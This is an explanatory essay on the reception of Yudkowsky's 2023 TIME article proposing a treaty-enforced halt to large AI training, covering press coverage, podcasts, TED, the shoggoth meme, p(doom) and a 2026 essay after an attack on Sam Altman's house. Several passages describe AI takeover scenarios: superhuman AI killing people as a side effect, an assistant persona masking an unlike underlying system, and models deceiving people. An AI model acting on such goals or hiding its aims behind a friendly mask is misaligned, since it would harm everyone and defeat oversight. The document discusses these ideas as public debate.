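In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that rival powers deter one another from racing to superhuman AI by being ready to sabotage any project that came close. The methods range from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on datacentres. In one respect the proposal goes further than Yudkowsky's, because it requires no treaty. A state would act on its own behalf against a competitor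 that had made no commitment.

The paper seems to have provoked more argument about whether the deterrence would work than accusations that its authors were calling for violence. They were writing for national security specialists, who are used to discussing attacks on other countries' facilities, and two of them had run large technology companies. A forum commenter gave a further explanation. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's sentence was not too different from an escalation ladder, the strategists' term for a series of increasingly harsh responses, but that Yudkowsky had given only the top of the ladder. He hadn't explained how to reach an international agreement, track the chips or detect cheating, and officials want to see such details before they believe that a person understands the size of the task. Officials also rarely have time to assess an argument from first principles, so they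 look for evidence or expert opinion instead. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was too confident of disaster and the article was far from the best strategy, but did not object to his writing it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 13 April 2026, after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky posted *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on LessWrong. He was answering people who argued that anyone who believes AI will kill everybody must end up endorsing violence, and others who claimed that the airstrike sentence was a disguised incitement to violence.

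He replied that violence by individuals could not prevent the disaster. If someone ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips, and if a researcher died, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity but only delay everyone's death slightly. Only a worldwide ban could work, he argued, and only governments can impose one. He compared the attacker's reasoning to that of a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. Even if the parent is certain of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He wrote that Altman should have only the law to fear, and no "fire in the night".

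Some commenters thought this left out the obvious point that trying to murder Altman is wrong. One explained that somebody who argues at length that terrorism wouldn't work sounds as though a better argument could change their mind. When others had pressed Yudkowsky on this, he had referred them to his old essay on why the ends don't justify the means among humans.

Others questioned Yudkowsky's claim that violence achieves nothing. One commenter, who wanted people to pursue legal local efforts, argued that slowing one company is worth something if a longer delay gives governments more time to act. Another thought the puppies were a poor comparison, because the attacker probably saw Altman as one of the causes of the race and hoped to gain time. A third suggested that the attacker wanted to show his commitment, and someone replied that, according to the criminal complaint, he had said exactly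 that. The person who replied had also heard that two protest groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, had already rejected the attacker's open interest in violence.

Yudkowsky cited statistics indicating that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but found no good evidence on movements that include both kinds. Another distrusted all such studies, arguing that successful violent movements hide what they did.

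### What he says about the wording now

In the same essay, Yudkowsky said that TIME had given him only one day to write his article, because otherwise it would no longer have been topical. He had still thought he was wording the airstrike sentence quite carefully. He expected even readers who saw it out of context to understand that he meant a government defending a ban, not "some guy with a truck bomb".

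He complained that people had since fabricated quotations in which he calls for "bombing datacenters" and for "nuking" them. He has a good case about "nuking" but is only partly right about "bombing datacenters". Anybody who puts that phrase in quotation marks under his name has made it up, but Futurism's headline was a paraphrase, and most people would call an airstrike a bombing. The paraphrase does leave out the agreement and the refusal to join it. He says that when critics tell him the difference is unimportant, he answers, "If it is worth it to you to lie about, it must be important."

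The proposal has become less drastic. In 2023 he wanted governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters. In 2026 he summarised a draft treaty by his organisation, under which governments would collect the specialised chips in a limited number of datacentres and allow their use only under international supervision.

He also now describes lawful force differently, as force that people can predict and avoid because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules they can learn. This answers the objection about countries outside the treaty better than his 2023 version did, because a country that hasn't signed can still know in advance what will bring an airstrike and avoid it. It doesn't settle whether the rule is fair. A reader in Russia pointed out that a government can write laws that people can't avoid breaking so that it can punish anyone it likes, and wondered how a ban would work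 in countries that use law this way.

His new example was North Korea, which he believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a secret datacentre, the United States and China should tell it that they were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would reply with a nuclear attack, but thought the possibility should not stop them. To show why the warning has to be plain, he wrote that Hitler had invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British diplomatic language for weakness. A commenter replied that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had persuaded himself that the British were bluffing. If so, the example weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because plainer wording doesn't help with a government that has decided not to believe the warning.

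Three years after the TIME article, people who agree with Yudkowsky are still explaining the sentence. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 podcast interview, Liron Shapira spent about four and a half minutes correcting the record on Yudkowsky's airstrike claims. Earlier in the interview, the host, Peter Clarke, had said that nuclear weapons still worried him more than AI from day to day. Shapira put the chance of a nuclear war that returns humanity to the Stone Age at about 1% a year, and the chance that an AI rapidly improves itself beyond human control at about 10% within the next year or two.

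## How did the argument travel from TIME to the White House and the news?

TIME dated Yudkowsky's article 6:01 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 29 March 2023. Less than 22 hours later, a reporter read six words of it aloud at a White House press briefing, and people in the room laughed. Some of the news stories that followed were about the article, while others were about the laughter and did not say that the words were Yudkowsky's. He spoke at greater length in three podcast interviews and a TED talk, all public by early May.

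### The briefing of 30 March

Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI late in a briefing by Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, according to the official White House transcript. Russia had detained Evan Gershkovich, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on spying charges, and three nine-year-olds had died in a school shooting in Nashville earlier that week. Just before Doocy's question, another reporter, apologising that it was not "a life-or-death question", had asked whether Biden would go to a baseball game that season.

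Doocy started with the pause letter. He said a thousand of the world's smartest people thought AI posed profound risks to humanity and wanted the government to regulate it, and he asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released the previous October, dealt with a number of the challenges in the letter. She added that the government had a "comprehensive process" under way and that she had nothing to announce.

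Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he did not name, had warned that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die." "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. The reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre told him again about the process and the blueprint, and said that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns in it.

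Finally, Doocy asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the subject very seriously but that she didn't want to get ahead of its findings. When she said he had described the risks very dramatically, he asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. She thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter returned to the subject of Gershkovich, calling it "a little more serious topic".

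Jean-Pierre used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times and never said whether she thought the warning was credible. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the blueprint's five principles, which concern safe and effective systems, discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, telling people when a system is in use, and letting them turn to a human instead. "Safe" could cover almost anything, but the blueprint didn't help her much because none of the principles limits how powerful a system a company may build.

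She also answered the question about the MIRI expert by talking about the pause letter, which Yudkowsky had refused to sign. Doocy had not mentioned the refusal or the TIME article, so viewers would have assumed the expert had signed the letter.

### What Doocy did to the sentence

In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI" under anything remotely like present circumstances is that everyone dies. Doocy told the White House briefing room that everyone would die if there was no indefinite pause in AI development, quoting six of Yudkowsky's words accurately but making up the condition before them.

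In Yudkowsky's version, people could survive without a pause if nobody managed to build a superhuman AI or if somebody first worked out how to align one. Doocy's version allows for neither possibility. It is also much easier to disprove, since a year without a pause in which nobody dies would appear to refute it. Yudkowsky had given no date, so a TIME reader could conclude from such a year only that nobody had yet built the kind of AI he meant. Doocy also spoke of AI development in general, whereas Yudkowsky meant large training runs.

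In Doocy's defence, the article has blunter sentences than the one he used. Near the end Yudkowsky wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die," without a "most likely." Someone who had read the whole article quickly might well have remembered it as Doocy put it, and a spoken question has to be short. Even in that sentence, though, people die because the AI is built.

The question about self-awareness moved the subject further from the article. Yudkowsky had treated consciousness as separate from the danger, but a viewer who heard the two questions in succession could easily think he feared a machine waking up, as in a film. That fear is more familiar than his, and perhaps more comfortable to laugh at.

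### Stories about the article and stories about the laughter

*Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, from the media news site Mediaite, was entirely about Doocy's exchange in the briefing room. It introduced a video clip and a transcript with remarks about a looming "robot apocalypse". It mentioned the pause letter in one sentence and named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME. In Mediaite's transcript, the laughter begins as soon as Doocy says that everyone will die. In the official transcript, the reporters laugh only after he asks whether that sounds good. This slightly changes how the reporters come across, since in the official version they may have been laughing at his deadpan understatement and not at the prediction.

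Mediaite also dated the briefing to Friday, although it took place on Thursday. The Independent made the same mistake on Saturday 1 April in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...* (Asher, 2023). One outlet may have copied the other, or both may have been misled by Jean-Pierre wishing everybody a great weekend at the end of the briefing. Biden was due in Mississippi the next day.

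The Independent's story was also about the moment, with some background at the end, and it made Doocy's paraphrase worse. Asher put the invented condition inside the quotation marks, so the MIRI expert seems to have written the whole sentence. Just after mentioning MIRI, he reported that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", which a reader would naturally take to be MIRI's letter. The Future of Life Institute had published it, as Asher wrote a few paragraphs later. He gave a short history of MIRI, including its past donors Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, but didn't name the man Doocy was quoting.

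Fox News, Doocy's own network, reported Yudkowsky's argument more carefully than Doocy had. It named Yudkowsky, described him as a decision theorist at MIRI, and explained that he thought the six-month pause too weak. It quoted his conditional sentence in full, along with the next one, in which he says he doesn't mean some remote chance. Readers could therefore compare Yudkowsky's words with Doocy's version, though the story didn't point out the difference. Jean-Pierre referred Fox's reporters to the National Security Council, which had not commented after more than 24 hours. Both senators in the story wanted some oversight of AI, but neither mentioned extinction in the quoted remarks. Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted AI to meet the same standards of ethics and privacy as other technology.

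Business Insider covered the argument and left out the briefing. Bhaimiya's *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology* named Yudkowsky at once and quoted the conditional sentence, then the airstrike sentence, including the words about a country outside the agreement. Of the stories here, hers gives the best idea of what he was asking for. She made one slip, reporting that he had explained that AI "does not care for us nor for sentient life in general." In TIME he expected this only if people built a powerful AI without enough preparation. She called his past warnings "bombastic" but quoted nobody who disputed his forecast. The closest she came to a second opinion was Sam Altman's remark that it would be crazy not to be a little bit afraid.

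In the first few days, outlets that went back to the article got the sentence right, while those that worked from the video clip got it wrong. VICE and Futurism also went back to the article, but focused more on bombs. Doocy's version outlasted the clip. On 10 April, RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023) gave it as Yudkowsky's "highly publicized claim", now with his name attached. The writer, who reports on AI and is optimistic about it, saw nothing to laugh at in the briefing, but for a different reason from Yudkowsky's. The writer worried that dire warnings might persuade governments to halt a technology that could greatly improve people's lives.

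People who already shared Yudkowsky's fears had mixed feelings about the clip. One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of Yudkowsky's article, compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which astronomers try to warn the public about a comet and television presenters joke with them. Another thought things were going a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month earlier, which was true of the publicity.

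### Speaking for himself

Doocy's exchange with Jean-Pierre took a few minutes. In the weeks after the article, Yudkowsky had nearly nine hours in total to explain his views. He spoke at the TED conference and was interviewed by Lex Fridman, who talks at great length with scientists and public figures, by Dwarkesh Patel, a younger interviewer with a particular interest in AI, and on the economics podcast EconTalk.

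| Programme | Date in 2023 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast | 30 March | 3 hours 18 minutes (video) |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 6 April | 4 hours 3 minutes |
| TED talk, with questions | Given in April | 10½ minutes |
| EconTalk | 8 May | 1 hour 17 minutes |

Fridman's interview probably had the largest audience of the three podcasts. Glasp, a site that summarises videos, lists 1.8 million YouTube views for it, about six times the figure for the Bankless episode, but doesn't date the count. Podcasts seldom publish their download figures, so outsiders cannot compare the audiences properly.

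Fridman released his episode on the day of the briefing. Its longest chapter, "How AGI may kill us", lasts 52 minutes, and the conversation ends with a discussion of mortality and love. Fridman's page links to *AGI Ruin* but not to the TIME article, so listeners could go straight to the longer argument.

Yudkowsky also answered Doocy's question about self-awareness more fully in the interview. He told Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become, and suggested an experiment to test whether its remarks about itself were more than imitation. Researchers could use a smaller model to find the passages about consciousness in the training text, remove them, train a model about the size of GPT-4 on the rest, and then ask it about itself. He admitted that removing everything would be hard because people constantly refer to their own thoughts, and that the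 result wouldn't be conclusive. Fridman let him talk about GPT-4 for over twenty minutes, which allowed more detail than a question about whether the president was worried.

#### Dwarkesh Patel

Patel recorded his interview on 30 March and published it a week later as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky — Why AI will kill us* (2023). He wrote in the episode description that he had spent four hours thinking of reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. They discussed the TIME article in the first nine minutes. Unlike the Bankless hosts, Patel raised his own objections and kept pressing them after Yudkowsky answered.

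Patel suggested that an AI trained on human writing would start out with something like human psychology, because it would have to simulate the thoughts that produced the writing. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer doesn't become her. Patel thought a child was a better comparison, since most children whose parents tell them to be nice do become nice instead of pretending for twenty years. Yudkowsky said the AI is more like a child told to behave like an alien. He said his own parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and he had learned to give the right answers without believing them. Patel pointed out that most people keep the religion they grow up in. Yudkowsky answered that the religions still around are the ones few people leave, and that one brought by aliens would lose many more followers.

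Patel then argued that training tends to favour simpler systems, and that a system that is simply nice is simpler than one with a hidden self that acts nice. Yudkowsky replied that developers train a language model to predict the next word of everybody on the internet and switch between them at the slightest cue, not to be any one person, so whatever does the predicting is unlike any of them. When Patel asked whether training on human text at least improved the odds, Yudkowsky allowed that it might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but said this meant "0% instead of 0%."

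Yudkowsky's reply about switching between people works best for the first stage of training, on text from the internet. Companies then train the model further to behave as one consistent, polite assistant, which is closer to the case Patel had in mind. Yudkowsky's broader claim was that such training would break down as systems became more intelligent, though he conceded that part of his reasoning was "not airtight". Patel said there was a difference between having reason to be wary and having no hope, but he didn't claim that the AI would be friendly. Yudkowsky never fully justified going from wariness to hopelessness, though listeners did hear which step in the argument the two men disagreed about.

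#### TED and EconTalk

TED invited Yudkowsky a few days before his talk and gave him six minutes without slides. He told the audience that he had more or less founded the study of AI alignment two decades earlier and believed he had failed. He also came closer than he had in TIME to predicting when superhuman AI would arrive. His "wild guess" was that it was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as important as the transformer, the design behind systems like ChatGPT.

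Nearly half the video is questions and answers. The host asked why AIs would turn on people when they don't feel envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of using up materials, to stop people from building a rival, or by consuming all the chemical energy on Earth. The host then said some people in AI feared Yudkowsky could be "a very destructive figure", and asked whether he thought anything was justified. He said he didn't think "anything" would work. Stopping AI, he said, required an international agreement between governments, backed by force against countries whether or not they had signed it. He rejected violence by individuals, as he had on Twitter in March, and said the best argument against it was that it would fail.

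On 7 May, bayesed (2023) reported on LessWrong, in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that a TEDx channel, one of the conference's local offshoots, had posted the talk before TED meant to release it. The channel had titled it "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence", which sounds like a promotion of the technology he wanted to stop. TED's own title is "Will superintelligent AI end the world?" A LessWrong user remarked that people assume the answer to a headline with a question mark is no.

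Forum readers disagreed about how well Yudkowsky had done. One commenter on *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* called the talk much better than his other appearances and credited the short format and TED's coaching. Another, who admired him and had entered the field because of him, still thought it was terrible and expected that having him as the movement's public face would be devastating. Some readers thought the TED audience had laughed out of nervousness, since people laugh at things that are too worrying to ignore, but others pointed out that he had been joking in places.

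Russ Roberts interviewed Yudkowsky for the EconTalk episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023). According to the programme's summary, Yudkowsky insisted that everyone will die once AI becomes smarter than people. This is closer to the TIME article than Doocy's question was, because it attributes the danger to superhuman AI rather than to the lack of a pause. But it still leaves out "most likely" and the condition about present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the same title doubted that anyone could bridge the gap between Yudkowsky and a general listener in an hour, and wanted something like WIRED's video series in which an expert explains one idea at five levels of difficulty.

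Roberts gave the other side equal room when he interviewed Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, later in May. Cowen (2023) shared the programme's summary of his case in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*. According to the summary, Cowen thought that people who expect AI to destroy mankind had not made a convincing enough case, and that they were too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that was far from certain. His complaint fits the airstrike sentence better than the pause letter, since Yudkowsky had asked for powers over computing that no government had.

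At the end of May the heads of the three leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A reporter asked the White House about the risk again, and the newsletter *AI #14* reported that this time "no one laughed."

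## How did reporters source the argument, and what did they leave out or change?

By the end of May 2023, reporters could explain why AI might kill everyone without citing Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind current AI, had left Google that month to speak about the dangers, and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement that used the word "extinction". Reporters who had relied on the TIME article in March could now quote eminent scientists. Some took much the same argument from these scientists and left out both Yudkowsky and the forum.

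Five short articles show how the argument changed as it reached general readers. Journalists at five news organisations wrote them between March and September 2023 to report the extinction warning. The comparison covers only what a reader could learn in a few minutes, so it excludes opinion essays, interview transcripts, and the long features and columns that the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Washington Post and Bloomberg Businessweek ran that year. The longer pieces may have conveyed the argument better.

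Two of the five appeared just after the TIME article. Business Insider's story quoted the airstrike sentence with its condition, and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) describes who fears what about AI. The Week's *AI*, a set of questions and answers, followed the May statement. In June the French news agency AFP sent out an explainer that newspapers in several countries ran, including Prothom Alo in Bangladesh and the Inquirer in the Philippines (27 June 2023), both under the title *Will AI really destroy humanity?* The last is Will Henshall's profile of Yudkowsky for TIME's September list of 100 people in AI.

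A reader needs five things to understand what Yudkowsky was claiming:

- the condition, that somebody builds superhuman AI by anything like present methods
- the reason everyone would then die, which is that nobody knows how to make such an AI care about people
- the difference between an AI with dangerous goals and an AI that is self-aware
- how sure he was, compared with other researchers
- the proposal, an international ban that governments would back with force

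| | Business Insider | Semafor | The Week | AFP, in Prothom Alo | TIME profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | TIME article | TIME article, pause letter | May statement, a survey, scientists | Bostrom, scientists | Interview, April 2022 post, Bankless, TIME article |
| Label for Yudkowsky | AI researcher | "AI safety evangelist" | Not named | Not named | "Controversial AI theorist" |
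| Who disagrees | Nobody | The two reporters | Unnamed experts | Two named academics | Nobody |
| Condition | Quoted | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Reason | One phrase, slightly wrong | Missing | An AI that takes orders too literally | The same, plus self-preservation | Missing |
| Goals or self-awareness | Not raised | Confused | Kept apart | Mostly kept apart | Not raised |
| Confidence | No comparison | No comparison | Others' median, not his | No figures | His 99%, no comparison |
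| International ban | Quoted | Missing | A shutdown, but no treaty | Missing | Present, loosely worded |

None of the five quotes a sentence of argument from LessWrong. Only Henshall used a post, and he took its title and a percentage. Business Insider and Semafor both worked from the TIME article within two days of its publication, but they ended up at opposite ends of the table, so the article's faults can't account for all the mistakes in the coverage.

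### Semafor's guide, from top to bottom

Reed Albergotti and Louise Matsakis published their guide on 31 March, less than two days after TIME put Yudkowsky's article online. Their main point, that people mean different things when they call AI dangerous, was a good one. They sorted the worries into killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security.

Yudkowsky first appears in their summary of the news, where he says that the dangers of AI "might" require destroying a rogue datacentre by airstrike. "Might" is fair to him, but the sentence leaves out the international agreement and the country that refuses to join it, so a reader can't tell who would bomb whom, or why.

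Yudkowsky appears again under "killer robots", after a list of films that includes *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Albergotti and Matsakis wrote that strange replies from chatbots had put believers in the killer robot theory, such as him, on high alert. This gets the cause wrong, because he had worried about AI for two decades before ChatGPT's release, and five weeks before their article he had told the Bankless hosts that ChatGPT didn't worry him at all. His example of how an AI might kill everyone involved proteins from a mail-order laboratory, with no robots.

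Each reporter then gave an opinion. Albergotti rejected what he described as a belief that "self-aware computers will soon take over as the dominant species on Earth." Yudkowsky had written two days earlier that the danger didn't depend on consciousness, and he had declined to say how soon it would come. Albergotti also thought the theory rested on the idea that AI was improving fast and would eventually become superhuman. Yudkowsky's distinctive claim was about what happens after that, and Albergotti didn't mention or answer it.

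Albergotti then recommended research into how AI models work internally, because it might detect models that deceive people. Yudkowsky had discussed this in *AGI Ruin* and explained why he didn't rely on it. The TIME article left out the point about deception, so a reader who had seen only TIME couldn't have noticed that Albergotti was answering Yudkowsky with a problem Yudkowsky had already raised. Albergotti also called for international treaties on autonomous weapons, but his article never says that Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty.

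Matsakis argued that the most extreme warnings came from a small group of people, many of them effective altruists, whose wealthy donors had shaped the way Silicon Valley discusses AI. She cited Musk's 2015 donation of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute as an example. She described their message as saying that people needn't worry so long as companies and charities close to effective altruism controlled the technology. That may describe some of the donors, but Yudkowsky had just asked governments to shut down every laboratory's large GPU clusters, with no exception for well-meaning laboratories.

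Matsakis had a stronger case when she complained that laboratories were publishing less about their models in the name of safety. Yudkowsky did want secrecy, and had suggested in February that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI". She thought secrecy kept outsiders from studying the models, and that talk of catastrophe had drawn attention away from badly paid data labellers and people whose faces end up in fake pornography.

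Semafor's guide thus gets none of the five points right, although it names Yudkowsky twice and seems to have been written with his article at hand. The main cause is the heading, which associates him with killer robots, so details such as the treaty and the mail-order proteins didn't fit.

### The profile in TIME

Henshall had the best access of anyone in the sample, because he interviewed Yudkowsky and worked for TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's writing. Even within one magazine, writers had room to describe Yudkowsky differently. The biography on TIME's author page describes him as widely regarded as a founder of his field, while Henshall introduces him in his first sentence as the "controversial AI theorist" in a badly lit selfie with Sam Altman and the musician Grimes.

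Henshall's profile said that the April 2022 post put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and then that Yudkowsky still believed there was a 99% chance of AI wiping everyone out, which leaves a 1% chance of survival. On the log-odds scale that the post proposed, the distance between 0% and 1% is infinite. MIRI's staff had also said that "0%" was loose wording.

To show that the post was no joke, Henshall reported that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement savings. A MIRI spokesperson told him that AI would be so disruptive, "for worse or for better", that ordinary retirement planning made no sense. The words "or for better" suggest that MIRI wasn't certain of death.

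Neither percentage comes with the condition that people build AI by present methods, and Henshall didn't explain why the AI would kill anyone. He did include the international agreements, which most short accounts omit. He wrote that they would allow airstrikes "in the case of violations", which sounds like action against a member that breaks the agreement. Yudkowsky had in mind a country that had never signed, so the profile makes his proposal look more conventional than it was.

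### The paper clips

The Week and AFP explained the danger with the same story. A superintelligent AI is told to make as many paper clips as possible, and it converts the Earth, including people, into paper clips. AFP credited the story to Nick Bostrom. The Week added what its writer called a more plausible version, in which an AI told to solve climate change decides that the quickest way to stop carbon emissions is to get rid of humanity.

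Yudkowsky expected a superhuman AI to understand its makers perfectly well and want something else, so better wording wouldn't help. In both stories, the AI instead follows its orders too literally. That version is easier to answer, because a sensible reader will ask why nobody could word the order better or build an AI that understands what people mean. By mid-2023, that reader could open ChatGPT and find that it usually did understand.

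AFP told the paper-clip story much as Bostrom does, but the story replaced Yudkowsky's reason with one that is easier to dismiss. The Week partly made up for this by saying that AI could wipe out people without malice while pursuing other goals, which is close to what Yudkowsky thought.

The Week took its explanation of the mechanism from Tom Chivers, whom it described as having written a book on the AI threat. The book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, is about the rationalist community, and its title comes from Yudkowsky's line about atoms. So The Week got its argument from LessWrong indirectly, through Chivers. The only trace of Yudkowsky himself is a remark that "the most extreme Cassandras" wanted to shut down AI research altogether.

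AFP's sceptics answered claims that Bostrom had not made. Kerstin Dautenhahn, who studies robots at the University of Waterloo, said AI was unlikely to give machines a desire to kill all humans. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin said that an AI-designed poison would be a "horrible, awful weapon" but no threat to the species. Nobody addressed the idea that people might die as a side effect. The agency also mentioned that Bostrom had apologised for a racist message from the 1990s, which has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off.

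The same explainer wrongly cites an experiment with a drug-discovery program as proof that language models like GPT-3 are very good at inventing chemical agents. The program, which wasn't a chatbot, produced 40,000 potentially poisonous molecules in under six hours.

### Who got it right?

Business Insider reported Yudkowsky's claims and proposals most accurately, mostly by quoting him at length. The Free Press, an American online publication, also quoted him in its introduction to an interview with Altman. Its quotation from the TIME article kept the words "under present conditions", which many others dropped. Alongside his warning, it mentioned the thousands of people who had signed the pause letter. It then asked Altman whether AI would end the world or start a better one, though as chief executive of OpenAI he had an obvious interest in the answer.

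The treaty can also be explained briefly. In a later article about a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, The Spectator took three sentences to report that the two men want an international treaty, which states should back with military force as a last resort if diplomacy fails.

An omission is fair if reading the full version wouldn't change a reader's understanding of the claim. "AI could wipe out humanity" is a fair summary of Yudkowsky's forecast. "Shutting down AI research entirely" misstates his proposal, because he wanted to stop large training runs and was willing to consider an exception for biology. "Self-aware computers" is not a fair summary at all.

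Some of the omissions and changes came from Yudkowsky himself. His TIME article left out the arguments about training, and a hurried reader could easily mistake its digression about consciousness for part of the case. The phrase "Death With Dignity" was his own joke. Other changes came from people who worked with him. The Bankless hosts called their episode "We're All Gonna Die", and the TIME headline included the phrase "Shut it All Down", which may be why later summaries speak of ending all AI research. That headline repeats the article's closing words, though, so the wording was largely his.

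### Hinton, and the long lists of dangers

As early as 3 May, O'Brien (2023) wrote in an Associated Press report, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that the new sources, computer scientists warning about AI, didn't agree on what the dangers were.

The statement at the end of that month deliberately hid its signatories' disagreements. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they kept it to 22 words because they held different views of the threat and how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, told the New York Times that a long menu of measures "dilutes the message." The statement was very newsworthy but contained no argument, so reporters had to find the argument elsewhere.

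The Los Angeles Times (2023) used the Center's own list of eight risks, which included chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, people becoming completely dependent on machines, and artificial minds that develop beyond human control. Only the last is Yudkowsky's subject. The newspaper then quoted Hinton's remark that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

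Hinton's remark about bad actors and Yudkowsky's argument lead to different policies. If the danger is bad actors, it makes sense to keep powerful AI in responsible hands. Yudkowsky argued that even a careful, well-intentioned laboratory would kill everybody, because it wouldn't know how to control what it had built. The Week's quotations from Hinton show that he has worried about both dangers, but a reader who saw only his remark about bad actors could have concluded that Altman was the right person to put in charge.

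### The shoggoth

A drawing of a shoggoth conveyed one piece of the forum's thinking better than most of the explainers did. A shoggoth is a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror story *At the Mountains of Madness*, covered in eyes and tentacles. In the drawing, it wears or holds out a small yellow smiley face. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces the picture's popularity to Twitter and LessWrong in late 2022 and early 2023.

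The smiley stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. This stage produces the friendly assistant that users talk to. The monster stands for the model before that stage, which had learned to continue any text on the internet.

Forum users also applied the picture to moments when the assistant's polite behavior broke down. The RLHF Book, a textbook on this kind of training, cites a February 2023 LessWrong post as an example. The post was about "glitch tokens", odd strings of text such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made a model behave bizarrely. According to the book, the meme went mainstream that spring.

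The shoggoth meme reached newspaper readers through Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist to whom Bing's chatbot had declared its love. After that conversation, a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", according to *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an Economist essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Roose wrote a column about the meme in May. The essay, which came out after his column, connected the meme with the rationalists' fear of superhuman AI. It argued that people had lived with such monsters for centuries in the form of markets and bureaucracies, which also digest huge amounts of human knowledge and have no human mind.

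The drawing makes the same point as Yudkowsky's reply to Dwarkesh Patel, that an actor who plays Buffy doesn't become her. It is a better illustration than the paper clips because it is about what training produces. But it can mislead. The monster looks malevolent, whereas Yudkowsky expected indifference. The mask can be taken off, which suggests that training from human ratings changes only the surface. Patel doubted that, and the drawing depicts Yudkowsky's view without giving a reason to believe it.

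### p(doom)

Newspapers also took a number from the forum, p(doom). According to Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, the term became prominent in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI. In July, *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (Eisikovits, 2023) explained the term to Fortune's readers, then argued that AI was more likely to wear away people's sense of what makes them human than to cause physical destruction. In December, Roose devoted a New York Times column to p(doom).

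Writers disagree about what the figure measures. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* describes it as the strength of someone's belief that superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades, and calls the notation "pseudo-scientific". Wikipedia refers to "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which can include a future where people survive but permanently lose control. Eisikovits wrote about large-scale catastrophe, which needn't kill everyone.

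A p(doom) figure may or may not be conditional on AGI being built. Someone might put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 85%, as Soares did in 2021, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 99%. Their chance of extinction by 2070 is 0.85 × 0.99, or about 84%, and they could honestly give either 99% or 84% as their p(doom). Henshall's 99% for Yudkowsky makes sense only if it is conditional, since Yudkowsky was campaigning for a treaty that he hoped would stop anyone from building AGI.

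The Week reported that AI experts in a 2022 survey put the median odds of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10%. That question asked about people failing to control advanced AI. When the survey asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, the median was 5%. A broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one, so the experts were probably giving impressions rather than calculating.

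Still, even a rough figure of 5% or 10% would have helped readers see that Yudkowsky was far more certain than most of his field, which they rarely learned from stories about him. None of the five articles compares his estimate with anyone else's. The Week reported the survey but didn't mention Yudkowsky, while TIME featured him and left out the survey. Someone who read only TIME might suppose that researchers in general put the chance at 99%, or that he was a lone crank, when many researchers put it at a few per cent.

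Yudkowsky also dislikes the term "p(doom)". He has complained that people trade these estimates the way they used to trade guesses about when AGI would arrive, and he would rather they say which policy they think would prevent extinction. Newspapers still reported the number, which fits in a headline.

Three years later, the argument still surprised people. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic among millions of people who had just discovered that researchers calculate the odds of extinction. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

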